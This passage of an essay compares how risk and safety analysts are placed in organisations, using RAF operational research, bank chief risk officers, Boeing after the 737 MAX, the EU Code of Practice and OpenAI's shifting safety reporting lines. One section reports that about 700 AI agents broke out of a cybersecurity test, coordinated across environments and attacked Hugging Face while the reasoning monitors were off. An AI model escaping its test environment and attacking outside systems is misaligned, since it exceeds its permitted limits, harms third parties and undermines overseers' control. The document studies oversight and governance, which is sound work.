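Nobody set priorities among the RAF's sections. According to the Air Ministry history, this mattered little at first and had the advantage that no outsider could come between a commander and his scientists. Methods also spread from one section to another, because Fighter Command's section supplied the heads of every later section except Bomber Command's. By the middle of 1943 the sections had spread to the Mediterranean and India, and the lack of co-ordination was becoming noticeable.

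Planned flying and maintenance spread slowly, even though it had sharply increased one Coastal Command squadron's flying. The work began in 1942, but Gordon did not join Thomson's staff until the beginning of 1944, and the Air Ministry did not form a branch to study manpower and maintenance across the RAF until that June. It created special research units for this work in the last months of the war. Coastal Command's commander had no authority to order other commands to use the method, and the scientists who knew it best worked for him.

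Similarly, although scientists were scarce, nobody had the job of comparing the section at RAF headquarters in the Middle East with Fighter Command's and deciding where another physicist would be most useful. The Middle East section reached full strength only after the battle of El Alamein, although the air force's most critical work had come during the preparations. Fighter Command was using many of its scientists to compile statistics. According to the history, the Air Ministry also did too little to explain to commanders overseas what a section was for.

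The history borrows a remark that Tizard made about something else to describe the sections as a healthy body with "no head to control its overall rate of activity and growth". Thomson's appointment was an attempt to provide that central control. In January 1944 a Deputy Directorate of Science replaced the Operational Research Centre. It gave Thomson a few able scientists to carry out investigations, and a second branch took over the Centre's work of circulating reports. This let him study questions that no command had asked. But the sections still answered to their commanders, so he could advise them but not redirect their work. He stayed for thirteen months, too short a time to judge whether advice alone would have been enough.

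The US Navy organised its anti-submarine scientists by function, which avoided part of the problem. One group belonged to the Navy but also served the Army Air Forces, which co-operated with it at least as much as the Navy did. The group could therefore pass methods for hunting submarines between the services without waiting for a commander to release a report.

Britain's three services kept separate operational research organisations for almost two decades after the war. Hansard (1964) records that the Defence Secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, decided to put their work under the control of his Chief Scientific Adviser. Most of the staff were to move to the Army's establishment at West Byfleet.

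## Banks and Boeing: measured effects of reporting lines, and rules drawn from them for AI

Britain's wartime services had only a handful of operational research organisations between them, and these differed in many ways besides their reporting lines. Banks provide a larger sample. Hundreds of American banks entered the 2007–2008 financial crisis with different arrangements for controlling risk, and each bank's share price gives a rough measure of how well it came through.

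A bank's chief risk officer measures and limits the risks the bank takes. Lending staff earn bonuses on this year's business, but losses on it may not appear for years, so the officer often has to argue against lending that looks profitable. A chief executive can order every department to cut back, much as a Commander-in-Chief could change the tactics of all his squadrons, but has usually approved the growth that worries the officer. The board of directors knows less about the daily business, but it can overrule the chief executive.

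### Thirteen banks and their share prices

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tried to measure what difference a risk officer's reporting line made. They examined the annual reports and shareholder documents of 372 American banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. For 85 of the larger banks, they could also find details of the risk officer's reporting line. They compared the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to the end of 2008, allowing for size, capital, type of business and earlier performance. Shares in the 85 banks lost an average of 26 per cent.

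Investment returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at otherwise similar banks, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Applied to the average loss, which left 74 cents of each dollar invested, these differences would leave 98 cents and 46 cents respectively. Profits over the two years differed in the same direction.

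These effects seem too large for the reporting line alone to have produced them. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of six, a single bank that does 60 points worse for an unrelated reason lowers the group's average by 10 points.

The other banks' reporting lines are also uncertain. Thirty-one of the 85 had a risk officer among their top executives, but Aebi and colleagues recorded neither reporting line for at least 20 of these. Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer* describes a later survey of bankers in which 81 per cent said that their risk officer reported directly to the chief executive. Practice may have changed, because most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk under the finance director. But some of the 20 risk officers may have reported to the chief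 executive without their banks disclosing it, in which case the six banks were unusual mainly in what they disclosed.

The main weakness is that directors who worry about risk may both ask the risk officer to report to them and discourage reckless lending. Their bank would then have come through the crisis well whomever the officer reported to. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not correct for this statistically. They did control for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, since banks that suffered then tended to suffer again. Among the 75 banks old enough for this test, both effects became slightly larger, at about 29 and 32 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but one episode nine years earlier is a crude measure of a bank's caution.

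Their results on board risk committees are also relevant. Having such a committee went with a return about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held in the year went with a gain of nearly 5 points. On these figures a committee had to meet

0.307 / 0.048 ≈ 6.4

times a year before its bank did as well as one with no committee. The average committee met about four times. Nobody should take the break-even point literally, but it suggests that a committee's existence on paper reveals little about its use.

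### The strength of the risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had better data but asked a broader question. They followed 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of each company's risk function. It combined six facts: whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether an independent director on the risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index did not include whom the officer reported to.

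The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Across the whole period this averaged 4.7 per cent a day. In the crisis years, companies whose index had been one standard deviation higher beforehand had about 11 per cent lower tail risk. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between companies.) Companies with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and better returns.

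Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether cautious banks might simply choose both stronger controls and safer lending. In one test they compared each company only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting differences in caution between companies. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 13 per cent fall in the following year's tail risk, enough to reduce an average bad day's loss from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. But a company could still have become more cautious at some point and changed both its controls and its lending. So they also predicted each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their controls after the 1998 crisis, which one company's growing caution could not affect. The result held, though companies of similar size may have had other things in common that reduced their risk.

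Ellul and Yerramilli also found that the banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than others did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists and shapes its controls. They thought that strong controls reduced risk, but also that changing attitudes affected both controls and risk, and that the two effects were very difficult to separate.

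They also split the index. The lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher share returns in the crisis years were associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, while higher profits on assets were associated with the risk officer's relative pay. This partly supports Aebi and colleagues' emphasis on the board. But neither half of the index explained changes in tail risk within the same company over time.

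### When the law required a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came close to an experiment. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already had these and others had to create them, so risk committees were no longer limited to cautious banks.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, compared changes in risk between banks that had to start complying and banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. They ran 120 versions of these tests, using five measures of risk. They summarised the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Risk was significantly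 lower in 3 per cent of the tests, significantly higher in 14 per cent and not significantly different in the other 83 per cent. Chance would produce a few significant results in each direction even if the requirement had no effect, so the 3 per cent is weak evidence that it reduced risk.

An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), did find strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. Someone who only compared banks before and after they appointed a risk officer could have attributed this general fall to the officer.

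In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk afterwards, but their share prices varied more from day to day. Banks with more risk experts on such a committee had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took. Stulz and colleagues found no benefit from having a committee during the crisis, which agrees with the earlier result of Aebi and colleagues.

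Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees, who said that their committees spent more than half their meeting time on regulatory matters. All the chairs who discussed their contacts dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, usually both in person and by telephone. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. Stulz and colleagues think that these committees monitor actively. They may well be right, but chairs are unlikely to call their own work a formality, and disagreement could be rare whether the monitoring is active or a formality.

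Analysts may also use their standing to encourage risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologist Frank Dobbin with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, argued that chief risk officers helped spread new and untested financial derivatives. The officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association release that the officers had tried to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed, and that other managers may have relaxed once someone else was in charge of risk. Bomber Command's scientists had a similarly narrow aim, which was to get the most bombs on target per aircraft lost.

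Individual cases can be found to support either side. Banking Dive reports that Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, before it collapsed in March 2023. But JPMorgan Chase had both a risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* reports that the London trading unit responsible also had its own risk officer, and that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the unit had misinformed senior management. A risk officer at headquarters who reports directly to the board can't pass on information that the business unit hasn't given headquarters.

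In the United States, the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company must report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The company must also pay the officer in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of its risks, so the rule covers part of the administrative line as well as the reporting line. The Dodd-Frank studies tested whether requiring a committee or an officer reduced risk, but did not compare reporting to both the committee and the chief executive with reporting to only one. The evidence that the reporting line itself matters still comes mainly from Aebi and colleagues' thirteen banks.

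### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing changed its reporting lines after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Until then its engineers had reported mainly to the managers of the aircraft programmes they worked on, and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. A programme manager is a product head, with a budget, a delivery schedule and airlines waiting for their aircraft.

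Some employees on Boeing's payroll certify designs on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives cited a 2016 internal survey of these employees in its final report on the 737 MAX, in September 2020. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

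In September 2019, on the advice of a committee of its board, Boeing announced that engineers across the company would report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a Product and Services Safety organisation, whose head, Beth Pasztor, would report both to Hyslop and to a new Aerospace Safety Committee of the board. Her staff would investigate undue pressure and safety concerns that employees raised anonymously, and would oversee the employees who certified designs for the FAA. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed the main claim in a shareholder lawsuit against the directors to proceed, noting that before the crashes the board had given no committee direct responsibility for aircraft safety.

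The most thorough official review came from an expert panel that Congress required in a 2020 law. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found that reorganising the management of the certifying employees had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. Boeing had changed whom these employees answered to for their technical judgements without fully protecting their pay and jobs. Bomber Command's scientists had more protection in this respect, at least formally, because a ministry outside the command employed them.

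The panel also described a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Some employees doubted that the channels for reporting concerns would protect them from retaliation. So although there was a reporting line to the board four years after the reorganisation, not all employees trusted it enough to use it.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certifying unit had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. With a separate reporting line, certifiers don't answer to such colleagues, but the colleagues can still press them for approval.

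Boeing's best-known failure of these years came in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts after a repair at the factory. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give manufacturing staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. The accident is weak evidence against the 2019 reorganisation, which moved engineers away from programme managers and was not mainly about factory work. But it does show that Boeing's larger safety effort, including a committee of the board, had not caught a serious weakness in production.

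We can't tell from Boeing's experience what would have happened under the old reporting lines. The expert panel relied on interviews and documents to judge the new arrangement better, and no other manufacturer made the same change for comparison. Still, Boeing's change is the closest industrial parallel to taking analysts away from a product head, and the official reviewers found a real but incomplete improvement.

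### The three lines model at an AI developer

Many banks divide this work according to the three lines model. The people who run the business take the risks and must manage them. A separate risk function sets limits, monitors the business and challenges its decisions. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the other two are doing their jobs. The current version of the model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors in 2020, allows managers and risk staff to work closely together but requires the auditors to be independent of management.

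Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that might help people break into computer networks. The research and product teams are responsible for this risk. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build the filters that block misuse. A separate safety team decides what the tests must cover, runs them or checks how others ran them, and tells the executives whether the model meets the company's standard. Internal auditors need not repeat the tests, but they might check that the safety team tested the same version that customers will receive, that nobody dropped a failed test from the record, and that the safety team got the computing time it asked for. They would report what they found to the board, even if the chief executive disliked it.

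The model can be awkward to apply to a real safety team, because the same researchers often build a safeguard and then measure how well it works. Under the model, building belongs to the business and measuring to the risk function. Someone who has spent six months training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests is not the best person to decide whether it refuses often enough. But the builder may know better than anyone where to look for failures. Coastal Command's section also combined these duties, and it corrected Williams's advice on spacing depth charges only once it had photographs of the attacks.

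None of the RAF's command sections had an internal auditor above it. The nearest equivalent was Butt's inquiry of 1941, a single check that Cherwell happened to request. A permanent auditor would make such checks without waiting for a powerful person to become suspicious.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies adopt the model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which he first circulated in 2022. He argued that it could expose risks that nobody was responsible for, make existing safety practices more effective, and help directors oversee management. The first benefit is probably the most practical. If the research team and the safety team each assume that the other is testing for some danger, writing down each team's duties should reveal the gap before the system is released.

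In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposed a permanent internal audit team, independent of senior management, that would report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Directors need to know how reliable the company's safety work is, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers noticing, and the harm may be difficult to stop once the model is in wide use. But most of what directors hear comes from the executives whose work they are supposed to judge. The audit team could identify practices that were not working, give the board a more accurate idea of the remaining risk, and take concerns from employees.

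Coastal Command's scientists needed their commander's permission to send a report outside the command. An internal auditor with a right to report to the board doesn't need the chief executive's permission to do so, but still depends on the company for information and employment. The auditor therefore needs a guarantee that the chief executive can't cut the audit team's budget or dismiss its head without the board's agreement.

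One objection is cost. A company with a few hundred employees may not want separate teams to build safeguards, test them and audit the tests, especially when a competitor has only the first. Audits also take time from the people who have to answer the auditors' questions. The objection is weaker for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, for which a dozen auditors would be a trivial expense, though the delay may matter more to them than the salaries.

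Expertise is harder to find. Few people can tell whether a test of a new model's abilities was good enough, and most of those who can are already building or testing models. The safety team loses any whom the auditors recruit, and any who are borrowed for a few months may be checking the work of colleagues they will soon rejoin. An ordinary auditor can find out whether the company followed its procedure, but perhaps not whether the procedure would detect the danger. Outside specialists can help judge that if the company gives them enough access.

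The whole system can also become a box-ticking exercise. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk officers and auditors often lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The commission thought that in much of the system, staff followed processes without using judgement. The Dodd-Frank studies and the time that risk committees spend on regulation suggest that the problem was not limited to Britain.

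Schuett wrote that internal audit might not be sufficient, but thought developers should not skip an obvious first step. That seems a fair defence if the alternative is no independent check at all. The evidence from banks is less encouraging for companies that adopt internal audit only because they have to. Stulz and colleagues found better results where the committee was both voluntary and staffed by members with expertise, and a regulator can require expertise more easily than it can make a company want the committee.

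The bank studies also measured damage to the banks themselves, through share prices and bad loans, whereas AI safety teams are concerned with harm to outsiders. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers may cause most of its harm to people who are neither shareholders nor customers of the developer. A risk officer who reports to a bank's board helps directors protect the bank's owners, whose interests include avoiding its collapse. Reporting to an AI company's board would help outsiders less, unless the directors had a duty or some other reason to care about them.

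### What the EU Code and other rules require

The European Union has turned parts of this thinking into guidance with legal consequences. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms from the models that could spread widely through society. The Act does not specify whom a safety team should report to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further in its chapter on safety and security.

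Companies that sign this chapter commit themselves to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides the work into four parts: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements are adequate. This is the three lines model with the board's oversight added. The Code also describes an arrangement that will count as meeting the commitment:

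- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees systemic risk.
- Executives who run activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own it.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk.
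- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance, with the support of an internal audit function or an equivalent, and of outside reviewers where appropriate.

Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements. Signatories must also give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under the Code, they should maintain a healthy risk culture, in which staff who assess risk are independent enough to do so without bias and can raise concerns without retaliation.

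The most important provision for choosing a superior separates monitoring from research and product development. A company whose head of research also oversees the monitoring of systemic risk does not fit the arrangement that the Code describes. But the chief risk officer may still report to the chief executive, who is responsible for research, products and revenue together. The Code leaves open who prevails if the risk officer wants to delay a release and the chief executive doesn't. It also doesn't require every safety researcher to work under the risk officer, so many could remain in research and build safeguards while others monitored the results.

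The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

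California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report serious dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. The law therefore lets these employees' warnings reach the board without going through their managers.

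## OpenAI: safety teams moved between chief executive, board and research head

In little more than three years, OpenAI's safety staff have worked at different times under the chief scientist, the chief executive and a vice president who also manages research. Over the same period, a board committee that had made recommendations gained the power to stop a release. About 200 people worked on safety there in May 2026, according to testimony that Lopatto and Field reported from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

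OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Each has its own board, though nearly all the directors sit on both. Sam Altman is the chief executive and Mark Chen the chief research officer. Outsiders know about the reporting lines below the board mostly from memos that reporters saw and answers that spokespeople gave them, and this information is patchy before March 2026.

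| Function | Period | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 2023 to May 2024 | Led by the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with Jan Leike; the remaining members then joined other research teams |
| Safety Systems | Late 2023 to March 2026 | Altman by the end of this period; earlier line unclear |
| Safety Systems | March to July 2026 | Probably Chen |
| Safety Systems | Since July 2026 | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
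| Preparedness | December 2023 to early 2025 | Its own head; findings went to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Preparedness | April 2025 to early 2026 | Several teams shared the work |
| Preparedness | February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, within Safety Systems |
| Preparedness | Since the end of July 2026 | Separate leads for each danger, under Saachi Jain, who answers to Glaese |
| Safety Advisory Group | Since December 2023 | The company's leadership |
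| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Led by Miles Brundage; his superior unclear |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Led by Joshua Achiam; his superior unclear |
| Safety and Security Committee | May to September 2024 | The full board, with Altman a member of the committee |
| Safety and Security Committee | September 2024 to October 2025 | The full board, without Altman on the committee |
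| Safety and Security Committee | Since October 2025 | The nonprofit's board |

### Superalignment and Preparedness

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company divided the work among three teams instead of replacing him, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely. Superalignment looked for ways to keep AI systems smarter than people in line with human intentions. Preparedness assessed whether new models had dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

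Superalignment's sponsor, Sutskever, was a co-founder, director and chief scientist of OpenAI, which promised the team a fifth of its computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Staff protested, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its other research groups.

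The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. So Sutskever could not get his safety team that computing power even from the top of the research organisation, though he probably had little influence left after November 2023.

The Preparedness team's findings reached the top of the company less directly. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the rules of December 2023, under which the team evaluated models and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed its reports. The chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time, and the board was at the top of the hierarchy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, states more clearly who decides. The group recommends safeguards but can't stop a release itself. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's safety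 committee oversees the decision.

An advisory body of this kind also depends on executives to submit models to it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until 2024, testified in the Musk case that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is only her account, and she now runs a competing company, but she gave it under oath.

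Preparedness changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare. A spokesperson then said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of all safety governance. Another former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

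OpenAI also closed two smaller teams. AGI Readiness worked on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. OpenAI closed it when Brundage resigned in October 2024. Altman had announced Mission Alignment that September, under Achiam, to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Because the team's job was to promote the mission rather than to test models or learn to control them, its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who judge its models, although some accounts call it the successor to Superalignment.

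### From Altman to the research chief

Until late March 2026 the safety and security teams reported directly to Altman. According to The Information, he then told staff he was giving up oversight of them to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. The teams had had direct access to the chief executive, but he evidently considered other work more urgent.

Chen probably took over the safety teams from Altman in the spring. He became chief research officer in 2025 with a brief to advance both "capability and safety", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*, and by July 2026 he was telling staff whom the safety teams would report to. This evidence is only indirect, and the security teams may have gone to someone else.

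The July change is better documented. According to WIRED, which saw the memo, Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became his interim replacement and reported to Glaese. A safety researcher with bad news about a model would therefore normally take it to Jain, who would take it to Glaese. Glaese presumably answers to Chen, who answers to Altman.

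### Safety inside research: for and against

Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and that the time between releases had become much shorter. He therefore wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

By the time a model is finished, the company has paid for its training and planned its launch. Safety staff who see it only then can ask for filters or a delay, but changing how the model was trained would mean repeating expensive work. If they had known the plans months earlier, they might have changed the training data or added a test halfway through. Knowing early matters more when there is less time before a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, although a spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a fair description.

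Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had made a similar case to The Information in 2024, after the company dissolved Superalignment. They said that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it encouraged each side to see the other as an opponent. Safety researchers also need the same computers as their colleagues. A superior who controls those computers can give safety teams access without asking another department, though Superalignment's experience suggests this doesn't always happen.

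The objection is that analysts then answer to the people whose models they judge. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* cites critics who say such a team is less independent, and less able to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. Suppose an analyst finds that a new model too often helps people break into computer networks, and recommends six more weeks of training. Glaese is responsible for both the safety finding and the research that would fall behind, and controls the analyst's budget. Even if nobody suppresses the finding, a manager who needs the model soon may settle for 500 test questions where another would ask for 5,000, or may accept a safeguard that has worked in nine trials out of ten.

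The Safety Advisory Group may not correct this. OpenAI describes it as a team of internal safety leaders, and all the safety teams have been under Glaese since July, so many of its members probably work for her. The group also advises a leadership that includes Chen.

Analysts who report to the designers of equipment can still speak out, as Fighter Command's scientists did in 1940, but those scientists worked at the headquarters of a commander who used the equipment. At OpenAI, the people who build the model work for the same organisation as those who decide whether to change it.

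Chen's argument is convincing for staff who build safeguards, since a safeguard works better if its designers know how the model was made. It is much weaker for staff who decide whether the safeguards are good enough, a job that belongs to other people under the three lines model. Glaese's post would not fit the arrangement in the EU's Code of Practice either, though the company may have assigned someone else to monitor systemic risk.

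An attack by OpenAI's models that July is relevant to both sides of the argument. About 700 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes the sequence of warnings. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. During these tests, it was not using the monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

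The missing monitors and the misunderstanding in May support Chen's position, because safety specialists who worked closely with the people running the tests might have caught both. The advice of 27 June is evidence against it, because staff had by then connected the activity with the test and still let the test continue. An analyst who did not answer to the people running the test might have insisted on stopping it.

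But the attack isn't evidence about the new reporting line, since most of these decisions came before Glaese took over. If the safety teams had already moved under Chen in March, he was responsible for both research and safety throughout, and this did not prevent the mistakes. Chen could reply that two groups can share a superior and still hardly work together, and that he was trying to change this.

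OpenAI has held models back since the reorganisation. In August it paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) after finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of cyberattack skill that its own framework calls critical. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

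These decisions count against the claim that a safety team inside research can never slow anything down. But they came within weeks of an attack that had embarrassed the company, when any management would have been careful. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and it is unclear whether the safety teams, Altman or the board initiated the September one.

### Was Preparedness disbanded?

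In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this without first asking the company for comment, then on 18 August added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

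The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Different people are now responsible for different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to head Preparedness, now works on AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams in 2025. That December it advertised for a single head of preparedness, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported. It divided the work again about five months after Scandinaro arrived.

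When the work is divided, a computer security specialist who sits with the engineers will probably understand a new model sooner than a central office would, and can see whether anyone acts on a warning. But each specialist judges only one danger, and the worst cases may combine several. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at breaking into networks and had also learned to organise themselves. A specialist looking only for hacking skill could have missed how much the ability to organise added to it.

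Someone therefore has to put the assessments together. According to OpenAI, that person is Jain, who also manages the staff who build the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to do this, but Agarwal, its chair in 2025, left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The chair was meant to change every year, so someone else may already have taken over. In its denial, the company said whom the specialists report to, but not whether anyone outside Jain's organisation checks the combined result.

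### What the board committee can order

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after the company dissolved Superalignment. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors on the committee, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who made up half of the board at the time. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. According to Obsolete, its members also included five senior staff, among them Mądry and Lilian Weng, then the head of safety systems. Altman and several of his subordinates were therefore reviewing their own company's work. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, expected Altman's membership to attract criticism.

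Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as the other members. According to OpenAI, the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests.

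The committee's present powers come from the restructuring of October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan for a year, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their consent. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
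- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything further they are told about safety and security.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

The last condition addresses part of the worry about applying evidence from banks to AI companies, because OpenAI's directors have promised to put the public first in safety decisions. Outsiders can't easily check whether they keep that promise, because a director can usually find a mission-related reason to release a useful product.

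The committee has used its power to delay releases. On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data had held up a release, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what the executives bring it. But Kolter was describing his own work, and neither he nor OpenAI has said which models were delayed, for how long, or what the committee wanted fixed. It is also unclear what would happen if Altman refused such a request.

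Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, discussed that doubt in *OpenAI*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the interview's summary, the committee has real power, but its members may lack the will to use it. Kolter's testimony only partly answers this. In 2025 the other three members of the committee also sat on the company's board, so any release they stopped would have been by a company they helped to direct.

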